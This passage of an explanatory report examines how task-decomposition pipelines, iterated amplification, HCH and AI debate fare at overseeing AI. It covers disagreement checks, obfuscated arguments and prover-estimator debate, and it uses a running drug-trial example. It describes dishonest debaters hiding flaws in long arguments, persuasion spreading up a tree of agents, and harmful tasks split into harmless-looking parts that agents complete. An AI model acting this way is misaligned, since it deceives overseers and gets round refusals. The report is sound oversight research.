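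| F1 score | "Are you sure?" | "I don't know" | Direct and Assistive differ | Direct and Incremental differ | "Are you sure?" or Assistive check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Mintaka | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| CRAG | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| FRAMES | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
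| MuSiQue | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Across GPT-5.1, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B, checking for disagreement did better than asking "Are you sure?" in 17 of 18 combinations of model and question set. The disagreement check's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.91. The exception was GPT-5.1 on CRAG, where the model often gave the same wrong answer both ways, so the Assistive check caught only 40 percent of its errors. The last column, where the model abstained if either method flagged the answer, has the best score for that combination.

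The published figures also imply that, on MuSiQue, GPT-5.1's Direct answers were right about 70 percent of the time when the Assistive answer matched and 25 percent when it did not, compared with 54 percent overall. On the easier Mintaka questions, accuracy was 86 percent overall and only about 90 percent when the answers matched, and the check missed 68 percent of the errors.

The check used five to six times as many tokens as a single Direct answer, while asking "Are you sure?" used about 1.3 times as many. A builder could instead use a similar number of tokens to ask the Direct question seven times and abstain unless at least four answers agree. On MuSiQue, that method caught 5 percent of GPT-5.1's errors, compared with 59 percent for the Assistive check.

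Repeated sampling did better when the researchers required whatever number of matching answers gave the best score, usually six or seven. Its average F1 score over three question sets was then 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, ahead of the Assistive check's 0.61. For Llama-3.3-70B it also scored 0.67, still well behind the Assistive check's 0.89. Choosing that number using the test questions favours repeated sampling, but the Gemini result suggests that for some strong models, splitting the question may help little more than asking it again.

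When GPT-5.1's Direct and Assistive answers differed, both were wrong in 67 percent of cases. The Assistive answer alone was right in 15 percent, and the Direct answer alone in 18 percent. Switching to the Assistive answer would therefore not have helped, which is why the method abstains. On a yes-or-no question like R, however, one of two opposite answers must be right, so a builder who knows how reliable each route is can favour one of them, as in the calculation above.

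### How often a machine-written decomposition is sound

The main experiments used only verified decompositions, so they did not test how the check performs when the orchestrator splits a question badly. Bad splits would cause false alarms about correct Direct answers, but they are also among the faults that a whole-question judgment should reveal.

To see how common such faults are, Madhwal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, write decompositions and inspected 120 of them, 20 from each question set. They judged 103 (85.8 percent) valid, meaning true to the question and to the intended chain of facts. In an automatic comparison, the model's decompositions covered about 87 percent of the steps in the verified ones and had about 8 percent more steps on average.

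The remaining 17 decompositions are 14 percent of the sample, close to the 15 percent chance of a wrong rule in the calculation above. With only 120 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 22 percent. After the judge's no, R would be 88 percent likely at the low end of that range and 76 percent likely at the high end. The comparison is rough, since a flawed decomposition can lead to the right answer more than half the time. These were also factual questions with a known chain of facts, and an orchestrator may do worse on a question like R, where someone has to decide what counts as a reason.

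### Supervising steps and supervising outcomes

Comparing the assembled answer with a judgment of the whole question tests only the pipeline's final answer, so testing the steps requires a review of each premise. Developers face the same choice when they train models. Ought places machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based systems (such as factored cognition), whose reasoning steps people supervise directly, to outcome-based systems, which developers optimise end to end by supervising only the results.

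In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps, using school maths problems. Feedback on final answers alone led to similar accuracy with less labelling, but getting the steps right required feedback on the steps or a learned substitute for it. A year later, Lightman and colleagues published *Let's Verify Step by Step* together with PRM800K, a large collection of judgments on individual steps. They showed that supervising steps can improve mathematical reasoning, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts.

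Outcome supervision has nevertheless become widespread, which *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) attributes to its low cost and reliability. A program can often check a final answer against a clear standard. Scores for individual steps usually come from a trained model, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that this model may be biased or may reward steps that only look good. But a final score does not show which step went wrong, and *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) points out that a model can earn it through memorised patterns or other shortcuts.

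Recent experiments suggest that supervision on outcomes and supervision on steps are useful for different purposes. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a model to estimate how likely each step is to break a correct line of reasoning or repair a faulty one. The model performed best when trained on both outcomes and steps. When trained only on outcomes, it was almost as good at picking the best of several complete answers, but its score for finding errors within solutions fell by 9.6 percent. When trained only on steps, it became much worse at guiding a search through partial solutions.

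*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for judging the final result also became better at locating the first wrong step. Their accuracy at this rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on multi-step agent tasks, less than in mathematics. The paper explains that judging a mathematical answer usually requires checking each step of the derivation, while an agent may fail by leaving out an action or gathering too little evidence, without taking any clearly invalid step.

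The drug-trial rule that omits bleeding fails in this way, so a judge who reads the whole record may catch an error that a review of the subanswers cannot. But only a review of the premises will find errors that cancel out.

The questions in these training experiments had known answers. On a new question, a pipeline can compare its assembled answer only with a judgment of the whole question, and that judgment may be wrong.

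### Questions beyond any single judge

Builders often decompose a question because it is too large or too specialised for one agent. A judge of the whole question then faces the same difficulty. The table repeats the earlier calculation for judges of different reliability, in the case where the pipeline's answer is yes and the judge's is no.

| Judge's reliability | Chance of R if the rule is certainly right | Chance of R if the rule has a 15% chance of being wrong |
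|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 92% |
| 60% | 99% | 88% |
| 70% | 98% | 82% |
| 80% | 97% | 73% |
| 90% | 93% | 55% |

A judge who is right only half the time doesn't change the pipeline's probability. Even with the doubtful rule, the judge would have to be more than about 92 percent reliable to bring the probability of R below one half. A judge that reliable might make the pipeline unnecessary, except as a record of reasons.

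The check is therefore weakest on the questions where it is most needed. A question about a familiar drug is easy to judge as a whole, and experts would probably notice an error in the rule anyway. If the evidence runs to thousands of pages from several fields, the orchestrator is more likely to leave out a premise and the judge is less likely to notice. The judge's reliability is also harder to measure on these questions, because few of them have known answers. A builder who assumes that the judge's 70 percent reliability on easier questions carries over will give its objections too much weight.

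A judge who cannot assess R may still be able to assess part of it, such as whether the results show that patients over 70 would benefit enough, which combines P2 and P3. The builder can compare that judgment with what the two subanswers imply, and do the same for other groups of premises that one agent can handle. Each comparison tests one part of the rule. The final step, which joins the parts, may still be too large for any judge to assess, and the comparisons will not reveal a premise that the orchestrator left out of every group.

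The judge's reasons can also be more useful than its yes-or-no verdict. If a judge with 55 percent reliability objects that a table reports bleeding in one patient in 20, someone can check the table. Once they confirm the figure, the objection no longer depends on the judge's reliability.

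## Whether systems built from aligned agents reach conclusions those agents endorse

When a question is too large for any single judge, a builder could try to combine many agents that people already trust into a better judge. AI safety researchers have studied this as a way to supervise AI systems on work that no person can evaluate. They call an agent aligned if it pursues the aims that the people responsible for it intend. The plan works only if a system of aligned agents is itself aligned. The drug trial gives reason to doubt this, since its three honest agents produced a conclusion that all three rejected.

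### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is a training method based on task decomposition, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe it for tasks that no person can perform or judge alone, such as making economic policy. A human expert and a model repeat a cycle:

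1. The expert receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the model answers the subquestion. The expert can ask several more, each of which goes to another copy.
3. The expert reads the subanswers and answers the original question.
4. The model trains on the question and the expert's final answer, so that it learns to give such answers without help.
5. The expert takes new questions, this time with copies of the improved model.

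At first the model answers at random, so it can't help the expert, and it learns only from questions the expert can answer alone. Once it has learned to answer those, the expert can use its answers to work out slightly harder questions, which the model then learns too. To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate how the expert writes subquestions and combines subanswers, and then produces the first model's training data.

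*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a method that repeatedly trains a model M to imitate Amp(M), a human who answers questions with access to M. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Beth Barnes explained that the first model imitates a person doing a small task, the second imitates a person who can consult the first, and so on, until one model stands in for a tree of people. If each person asks three subquestions and every model imitates perfectly, the tenth model does the work of 29,524 people.

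Christiano and his co-authors tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program replaced the human expert. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions rather than tens of millions of solved examples. The researchers say the experiments do not show whether people can decompose real tasks. Shin and colleagues ran a similar cycle, training models on assembled answers, but they too supplied the decomposition.

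Christiano and colleagues explain that the model's only definition of a good answer is implicit in how the expert combines subanswers, which usually involves value judgments as well as facts. A badly chosen connection rule can therefore teach the model the wrong aims.

The trained model also does not preserve the decomposition. It learns to answer questions, possibly by a method the expert never used. Its reply is a judgment on the whole question, and there may be no subanswers to check.

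### HCH, the idealised tree

This training approximates a tree that Christiano calls HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a short time to answer a question but can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without limit. Ought's thought experiment with 10,100 assistants is a tree of this kind that stops after two levels.

HCH helps separate two reasons a trained model may give a bad answer. The model may imitate the tree poorly, or the tree itself may give a bad answer, in which case better imitation won't help.

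### Three claims about endorsement

The hope is that a tree of agents with good aims keeps those aims. For any particular conclusion, this hope combines three claims:

- Steps: each agent endorses the answer it gives to its own subquestion.
- Rule: the agents endorse the way the tree combines the answers.
- Conclusion: the agents endorse the final answer after seeing all the evidence.

The drug trial example shows that the conclusion claim can be false when the other two are true. Suppose all three agents have read the full trial record and still hold the views described earlier, and the orchestrator asks each agent about a premise which that agent happens to accept.

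| | Premise it judges | Its answer | The rule | Its view of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | P3 (over 70) | Yes | Accepts | Rejects, because it thinks P1 is false |
| Agent 2 | P1 (randomisation) | Yes | Accepts | Rejects, because it thinks P2 is false |
| Agent 3 | P2 (benefit) | Yes | Accepts | Rejects, because it thinks P3 is false |

Every agent answers sincerely and accepts the rule, yet all of them reject the conclusion.

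In HCH, a person at the top reads the subanswers and decides what follows from them, so at least one person accepts the final answer when giving it. But that person's acceptance depends on trusting the subanswers. If they later read the trial record and agreed with agent 1 about the randomisation, they would no longer accept the answer.

The conclusion claim follows if one consistent agent, with the same evidence throughout, accepts every premise and the rule. Copies of one person come closer to this than three different experts do. But copies that read different documents can disagree, and small doubts about individual premises add up in a large tree, as in the preface paradox.

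### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2018 Yudkowsky argued that a system can behave badly even if all its parts behave well. He adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for producing replies in Chinese. Searle used it to argue that such a system does not understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the system could understand Chinese even though the person does not, but that the person would then have no control over what it says. If the system ordered a meal, for example, the person's taste in food would not affect the order.

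He argued that an agent can apply its good aims only to what it understands, so those aims may have no effect on a plan that no agent in the tree understands. He asked how agents who know arithmetic, and who each have one day in which they can learn algebra, could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks that depends on calculus. He suspected they could do it only by carrying out a procedure whose purpose none of them understood. Letting them depart from the procedure would not help, because they would not know when to do so.

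Christiano replied that he had never assumed a system of aligned parts must be aligned. He thought misalignment results from particular kinds of optimisation, meaning searches for whatever scores best on some measure. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them to make them more capable without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could still carry out a harmful search together. He thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be decomposed, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

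On this reply, the steps and the rule are not enough, and the way the tree searches must also meet a condition. That condition is hard to check from inside a single step. For instance, workers might write a thousand summaries of the drug trial, clinicians might rate how convincing each one is, and the pipeline might keep the highest-rated summary. All the workers may write honestly, but the winner could be the summary that happens to make the bleeding easiest to overlook. The clinicians would endorse the result because the search had selected for their approval.

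### Making bad behaviour rarer

Yudkowsky also questioned whether a model can imitate a person closely enough to keep that person's aims. An exact imitation would keep them, but he expected it to require a system more capable than the person, and he saw no guarantee that an approximate imitation would. Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible, but he hoped that a more capable overseer, produced by amplification, could inspect each new model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a similar check, in which Amp(M) oversees M during training.

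Christiano also proposed reliability amplification, which uses several copies of an agent that occasionally behaves badly to build one that does so less often. The simplest version takes a majority vote. If each copy behaves badly in 1 percent of cases, independently of the others, a majority of three does so in about 0.03 percent. In a tree of 100 answers where a single bad one spoils the result, using votes of three instead of single copies lowers the chance of a spoiled result from 63 percent to about 3 percent.

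Reliability amplification, like MAKER's voting on the Towers of Hanoi, works only if the copies fail independently and someone can tell when their answers agree. It also improves only the individual answers, not how the tree combines them, so it would not prevent the result in the drug trial.

### Wentworth's case against factoring problems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that people are bad at dividing up most intellectual work and that ordinary companies already show this. He wrote that most people in a bureaucracy honestly try to help, but bureaucracies still perform badly because coordination is difficult. He also cited an experiment in which people took short turns working on programming puzzles and passed on their notes. Ought reported that they solved four of 40 puzzles.

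One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows little law and the lawyer doesn't know the business, so Wentworth expects an owner who is also a legal expert to write a much better contract than the two of them together. For centuries, companies have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but they have found no general solution. An orchestrator and a specialist worker are in much the same position, because neither knows which of the other's facts will matter.

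He also described how a tree of well-meaning people could spread bad ideas. Someone far down the tree might set aside their subquestion and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive, the next person passes it up. In a very large tree with many such messages, the ones that reach the top are those people most want to repeat, whether or not they are true.

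Critics replied that economic theories of why organisations work badly assume the members have different interests, whereas the members of HCH are copies of one person. They added that a tree of copies would have almost unlimited labour for coordination. Wentworth answered that even people with the same goal struggle to work out who contributed what and which parts of the work matter. He had seen this in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal.

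Critics also pointed out that assembly lines and competitive markets divide production successfully. Wentworth accepted these examples but argued that a general method for aligning AI must decompose nearly every problem, since a single part that resists division can block the rest.

This last argument is weaker against a pipeline with a narrow purpose. The warranty claim divides well, and the pipeline's builder does not need every other question to divide well too. The evidence from companies is also indirect, because language models can read far more shared material than an employee can and do not tire of explaining things to one another. However, models lost accuracy when they answered isolated subquestions, which suggests that some of the same difficulties affect AI systems.

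Most of Wentworth's examples concern poor results rather than bad aims. If a tree cannot write a good contract, a user may notice and correct the problem. The persuasive messages are closer to Yudkowsky's concern, because they can lead a tree of well-meaning people to endorse something false.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Research on debate, a method in which two AI models argue for different answers and a human judge decides between them, revealed a more specific difficulty. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument made of steps a person can judge may be far too long to write out. The debaters therefore divide the question into parts, divide one of those parts again, and continue until they reach a step small enough for the judge to assess.

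*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of this method, many on physics questions, with human debaters and judges. In these tests, a dishonest debater could often produce an "obfuscated argument". Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who claims that it has none can split the claim in two, saying that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one half is false but cannot say which. If the honest debater could pick the false half each time a claim was split, they could find the factors, which no known method can do in a reasonable time.

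Checking steps at random rarely helps. If an argument has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 100 of them has a 1 percent chance of finding it. Each step the judge checks appears sound and the rule appears valid, although both debaters reject the conclusion. In the drug trial, by contrast, each agent can name the premise it rejects, so the earlier procedure can be used to check that premise. With an obfuscated argument, there is no checkable reason for the procedure to use, so the builder has to abstain or report both answers.

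Distrusting every long argument would be too simple, because honest arguments can look like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest physics arguments, and each partial argument had about 30 steps. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a single step, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

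Barnes and Christiano concluded that an argument deserves trust only if random checks would probably find any flaw in it. So it must be short, or robust enough to be right unless many steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions have no such argument. For example, an expert may know an answer from long experience but be unable to justify it in steps a layperson could verify.

This finding applies to iterated amplification as well as debate. Amplification has no debater trying to mislead anyone, but honest agents can still assemble a long argument with a hidden mistake.

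### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. One model, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.

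The prover earns a reward when it identifies an error in the estimates and whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose it divides a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true and the main claim a zero percent chance. These probabilities are consistent, as in the preface paradox.

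If the prover picks a subclaim and says the estimate is too low, it is right nine times in ten, and the estimate is then too low by ten percentage points. The tenth time, the estimate is 90 points too high. In a simplified version where the truth then comes out, the prover's expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so it gains nothing by hiding a flaw that it cannot find either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results:

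- Completeness: an honest prover can guarantee itself a certain minimum reward against any estimator, if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is stable.
- Soundness: for any prover, some estimator with comparable computing power can keep the prover's average reward close to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly. This holds even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated.

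Together, these results give the prover a reason to answer correctly.

Stability limits how much doubt about the subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument is stable with factor ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, and the claim is that most studies do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4 percent chance of being overturned, however the errors are related.

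If a rule joins k true premises with "and", ρ equals k, because the errors could all occur in different cases. This is the same limit on combined doubt calculated earlier for the drug trial. The protocol allows such rules but handles them no more efficiently than simple recursive debate does. The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d under the protocol and as q^d under simple recursive debate, where d is the number of levels and q is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims and five levels, the protocol needs about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10.

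The proof also makes demanding assumptions. If the tolerance for failures is set at 1 percent, it implies that a prover using its best strategy, against an estimator that responds as well as it can, answers more than 95 percent of questions correctly. But with a ρ of 4 and five levels, this requires that the prover lack a stable argument on at most about 2.4 questions in a million. The same limit applies to questions where it does not know all the subanswers. The upper bound on the estimator's computation includes the factor q × 2^(3q), which is about 1,500 for three subclaims per level and 11 billion for ten. A trained model might need far less computation, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

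The proof treats the human's judgment in the last round as correct, and the researchers list systematic human errors as an open problem. If the prover knows the right answer but has only an unstable argument for it, the protocol rejects the argument. The researchers consider this the safe choice, since the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. For mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a proof, they suggest checking the proof by computer instead.

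A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The definition of stability now uses the probability of each subclaim on its own instead of conditional probabilities. The paper reports no experiments with language models, but it recommends that anyone running them give the two models different roles, ask for explicit probabilities and train the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

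### When rejection is not a failure of alignment

Prover-estimator debate rewards correct answers whether or not the agents would endorse them. That is reasonable, because an agent can reject a conclusion even when it serves the agent's aims. A system that could report only what its agents already believed could never make a discovery that surprised them, and Christiano and his co-authors proposed amplification for tasks "beyond human scale", including advancing science.

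An agent can fail to endorse a conclusion that serves its aims, and it can also endorse one that works against them. The clinicians wanted to protect patients, but they approved the most convincing summary of the drug trial, which led them to overlook the bleeding.

| | The conclusion serves the agents' aims | The conclusion works against their aims |
|---|---|---|
| They endorse it after seeing the evidence | The system works as intended | Something misled them, such as a summary selected for its persuasiveness |
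| They reject it after seeing the evidence | A discovery they misjudge, as when each is wrong about a different premise | They can see the harm in the whole, though none saw it in its own part |

The last case can occur without any mistake about the facts. Harmful work can be divided into parts that look harmless, so agents that would refuse the whole task may still complete it. Asking the agents only whether they stand by their own answers would not reveal the problem, because each of them does.

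When an agent rejects the conclusion, a builder can learn more by asking it separately whether the conclusion is true and whether it would object to acting on the conclusion if it were true. An agent that doubts the randomisation disagrees about a fact, and the trial's records may settle the matter. If the agent accepts that the drug prevents strokes but says that these patients would not accept the risk of bleeding for that benefit, more evidence about strokes will not resolve its objection. The hospital then has to decide whether the pipeline had the right aim.

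## Whether a conclusion no agent believes can be justified

Suppose the hospital has decided what it wants from the drug and now has to decide whether to believe the pipeline's conclusion. Philosophers call a belief justified if the believer has good enough grounds for it or formed it in a good enough way. A justified belief can still be false, as when a careful doctor relies on a good test that gives a wrong result. Knowledge requires that the belief also be true.

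The drug trial raises the question of justification in two forms:

- Rejection: Three agents judge every premise, and each premise passes by two votes to one, but all three agents reject R.
- No view: Three isolated workers each accept the one premise they judge, and none of them has a view on R.

In both cases the pipeline's conclusion is R, although none of the agents that judged the premises believes R. Whether that conclusion is a justified belief depends partly on whether it is a belief.

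### What it takes for a group to believe something

On a summative view, a group believes something if enough of its members believe it. On that view, the pipeline does not believe R in either case, so it has no belief to justify. On a non-summative view, a group can believe something that few or none of its members believe. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, for example, holds that members form a group belief by jointly committing to it, whatever each thinks privately.

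Goldman (2004), in *Group Knowledge Versus Group Rationality*, explains how Pettit reaches a non-summative view. A group with a common purpose makes connected decisions over time, and to keep them consistent it sometimes has to adopt a judgment that many of its members reject. Pettit concludes that such a group has beliefs of its own.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects to the view that joint acceptance is enough for group belief. If the board of the tobacco company Philip Morris could make the company believe that smoking is safe just by agreeing to accept it, the company would not be lying when it told the public so. The reviewer of her book *The Epistemology of Groups* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds this objection effective. A similar worry applies to pipelines, because a builder could choose a rule that leads to a convenient conclusion and then present that conclusion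 as the system's sincere belief.

### When a reliable procedure is enough

List starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition of knowledge. An agent knows a proposition if it is true, the agent believes it, the agent would believe it if it were true, and the agent would not believe it if it were false. List applies this to groups and uses positive and negative reliability to measure the last two conditions. A group also needs an established way to endorse a proposition as its own. A court that announces its findings has one, unlike the people who happen to be in London's Leicester Square at the same moment.

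The definition does not mention the members' views on the conclusion, so the pipeline can know R in both cases if R is true. How well it meets the conditions depends on the procedure. Under the Condorcet model, the no-view pipeline does worse than three agents who all vote on every premise. This is only because nobody can outvote a mistaken worker, and the workers' lack of a view on R plays no part.

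In this model, the three agents' rejections of R are not additional evidence against it. Each agent rejects R only because it rejects one premise, and the procedure has already counted its vote against that premise. If a single agent had cast all three votes against the premises, the other two would accept R, but the probability of R would be the same.

A procedure that is reliable overall can still be unreliable in some cases. Suppose each premise is as likely to be true as false before the vote. The table shows how often R is true when three agents vote on every premise and the pipeline accepts R.

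| Reliability of each agent | All accepted conclusions | Only those where every premise passes by two to one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91.8% | 72.9% |
| 0.75 | 60.1% | 42.2% |

All three agents can reject an accepted R only when every premise splits two to one, so the last column applies to that case. One can describe the process behind a belief more broadly or more narrowly, and its reliability depends on the description. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Here the vote counts are on record, so the hospital has no good reason to use the broader figure.

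Process reliabilism, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, is the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. Alvin Goldman developed this view for individuals and later extended it to groups. In his 2004 paper, Goldman argues that a group's procedure should aim at truth even if that means giving members unequal votes. He imagines a weather bureau with two forecasters who are right 90 percent of the time and three who are right 60 percent of the time. A majority vote is right 87.7 percent of the time, less often than either of the two better forecasters alone. The best weighted vote, which follows the two better forecasters when they agree and otherwise lets the other three decide, is right 92.7 percent of the time.

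In 2014 Goldman proposed social process reliabilism, which treats combining members' beliefs as similar to a step in one person's reasoning. Other things being equal, a group is better justified in believing something if more of its members justifiedly believe it and fewer justifiedly reject it. If we applied this principle directly to R, the group's justification for R would be as weak as possible in the rejection case. But the pipeline combined the agents' views on the premises and deduced R from the result. If the two agents that accept each premise do so justifiedly, the group has some justification for each premise and therefore some for R. The principle does not specify how much justification R receives, and the preface paradox shows that R can deserve far less confidence than any of its premises.

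In the no-view case, every worker that judged a premise accepted it, so each premise has the support of everyone asked. That share is misleading on its own because it ignores how many workers were asked. If each agent has a reliability of 0.9 and a premise starts with an even chance of being true, a yes from a single worker makes it 90 percent likely, while four yeses out of five make it 99.9 percent likely. The phrase "other things being equal" allows the number of workers to be considered as well.

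Goldman's account also depends on how each member formed its belief, while List's measure depends only on how often the answers are right. If a worker accepts P2 because it misread a table, then on Goldman's account its answer adds nothing to the group's justification, even if P2 happens to be true.

### When members have to believe the conclusion

Lackey ties a group's justification more closely to its members. Silva (2017), in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible Group Belief*, quotes the two conditions she set out in 2016, which in simpler terms are:

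- Members: A significant share of the operative members, those with a role in determining what the group believes, justifiedly believe the conclusion, and their grounds are coherent when combined.
- Evidence: If the members disclosed all their relevant evidence and discussed it rationally, as their duties require, they would not find anything that left the conclusion insufficiently probable.

In *Lackey on group justified belief and evidence*, Brown summarises the evidence condition as covering both what members know and what they should have known.

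Requiring members to believe the conclusion makes it harder for a group to adopt whatever belief suits it. Nagel (2023), in *New frontiers in epistemic evaluation*, points out that a determined company could still fill its board with people who sincerely think smoking is harmless. The builder of a multi-agent system could do much the same by giving the worker agents only favourable studies.

The rejection case and the no-view case both fail the condition on members. This seems right when the agents have good reasons to reject R, but it is harder to accept when they have no view. Koscholke (2020), in *Justified Group Belief, Group Knowledge and Being in a Position to Know*, offers a counterexample that resembles the no-view case. The founder of a lemonade company protects its recipe with a password that has one character per employee. She tells the first employee the first character, say K.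 She tells the second employee that if the first character is K, the second is 7, and so on. No employee has a belief about the last character, but together they can work it out.

Koscholke argues that the group knows the password. Someone who could only exchange notes with whoever was in a closed room might be unable to tell whether the room held the group or one person who knew the password. The group could also properly act on the password, for instance by using it to reveal the recipe.

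Lackey's earlier work suggests replying that the group is only in a position to know the conclusion and does not yet know it. In her example, a person with an unopened letter on the desk does not yet know that it contains a friend's confession. Koscholke answers that people can know things they have never considered. For example, someone who knows that today is Thursday also knows that either today is Thursday or it is raining in Peru. He admits that none of his arguments is conclusive.

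The comparison with the letter is weaker once a pipeline has run, because the orchestrator has combined the subanswers and stated R. The orchestrator may even satisfy the condition on members. Koscholke notes that, for Lackey, a single member can count as a significant share if that member decides for the group. An orchestrator that trusts the workers, believes R and decides the final answer could be that member. A simple program that checks for three yeses could not, since it has no beliefs about drug trials. Two pipelines with the same evidence, subanswers and rule could therefore differ in whether their conclusion is justified, which is odd if the orchestrator contributes only the last, obvious inference.

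### When the group has to respond to its evidence

Silva keeps Lackey's idea that members' evidence limits what a group can justifiedly believe, but he does not require the members to believe the conclusion. On his account, a group justifiedly believes something on the basis of certain evidence if and only if:

- that evidence is a sufficient reason to believe it, and enough operative members do not hold further evidence that makes the reason insufficient;
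- the group believes it responsibly, which means that enough members fulfil the duties of their roles and the group properly bases its belief on the evidence.

Silva describes a jury whose members all think the defendant is guilty, but only because they read in tea leaves that the evidence is strong. In the jury room they ignore the tea leaves and reach the same verdict by sound reasoning from the evidence. Silva concludes that the jury's belief is justified although no juror's is. In another case, every member of a company board believes a claim after studying complicated charts. Days later each privately loses confidence, but still assumes that the others believe the claim and continues to act on it for the board. Silva thinks the board still believes the claim and is justified in doing so.

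In the rejection case, this account makes the agents' evidence more important than their verdicts. If agent 1 has found an email showing that the doctors could guess who would receive the drug, that evidence could defeat the pipeline's justification for R. But if agent 1 has only misread a procedure that the others read correctly, the total evidence may still support R. Silva doesn't say how many members must hold a piece of evidence before it counts, though he thinks one can be enough in some groups.

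Silva's examples help less with workers who have no view on the conclusion, because his jurors and board members all believed it at some point and isolated workers never did. He lists several ways for a group to base a belief on evidence. In each, enough members believe the conclusion or are jointly committed to it, either at the time or earlier. He offers these as sufficient conditions, so there may be other ways. He also reports that people find a case much less convincing when the group's members never believed the conclusion.

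| Account | All three agents reject R | The workers have no view on R |
|---|---|---|
| List | The pipeline can know R if R is true, but split votes make R less probable | The pipeline can know R if R is true, but single workers are less reliable than a panel |
| Goldman | R may have some justification through the premises | R may be justified if each worker's answer is |
| Lackey | R is not justified | R is not justified, unless an orchestrator that believes R counts as the deciding member |
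| Silva | It depends on whether the agents hold real evidence against R | The account leaves this open |

### Evidence that the procedure never asks for

The strongest objection to relying on reliability comes from the drug-trial rule that omits harm. If the worker on P2 has read about the bleeding, the pipeline concludes R even though one of its workers has evidence that defeats R. In the rejection case, the procedure at least counted each objection before outvoting it, whereas here the objection is never put to a vote.

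On Lackey's and Silva's accounts, R is not justified if this worker's evidence counts towards the group's total. Silva supports this with a case based on Lackey's work. Three detectives each have strong evidence that one man, acting alone, stole a painting, but each suspects a different man. All three infer that someone stole the painting, and each is justified because none knows what the others found. Silva and Lackey hold that the team is not justified, since the combined evidence undermines itself. One could reply that evidence against three different suspects still suggests a theft. The bleeding is a clearer example, because it counts directly against giving the drug.

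The conclusion can also be unjustified if no worker saw the bleeding figures but one should have looked for them. In another of Silva's cases, detectives stop investigating after ten minutes, though five more would have shown that the curator had moved the painting for an exhibition. A pipeline that skips an easy and obviously relevant check has a similar fault.

Reliabilists can reply that justification does not require perfection. A procedure that is right 95 times in 100 will miss something in the other five cases, and someone can usually identify the missed fact afterwards. A pipeline that often ignored decisive evidence would have a poor record. Silva thinks Lackey's evidence condition is too strict, because a group could lose its justification if even an unlikely discussion would have revealed a sophisticated objection. This reply is less convincing in the bleeding case, because a worker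 had already read about the bleeding.

Berker (2015), in *Reply to Goldman*, explains why a good overall record may not be enough to justify a belief. He imagines someone who concludes, of every number they consider, that it is not prime. If all numbers with three to thirty digits are equally likely to come up, this person is right about 98.5 percent of the time. Yet the belief seems unjustified whenever the number is prime, because the process gets every prime wrong. Berker is writing about individuals, but a pipeline that never checks for harm has the same structure. If four of every 100 drugs it accepts are unsuitable only because of harm, it can be right about the other 96 but cannot detect any of those four.

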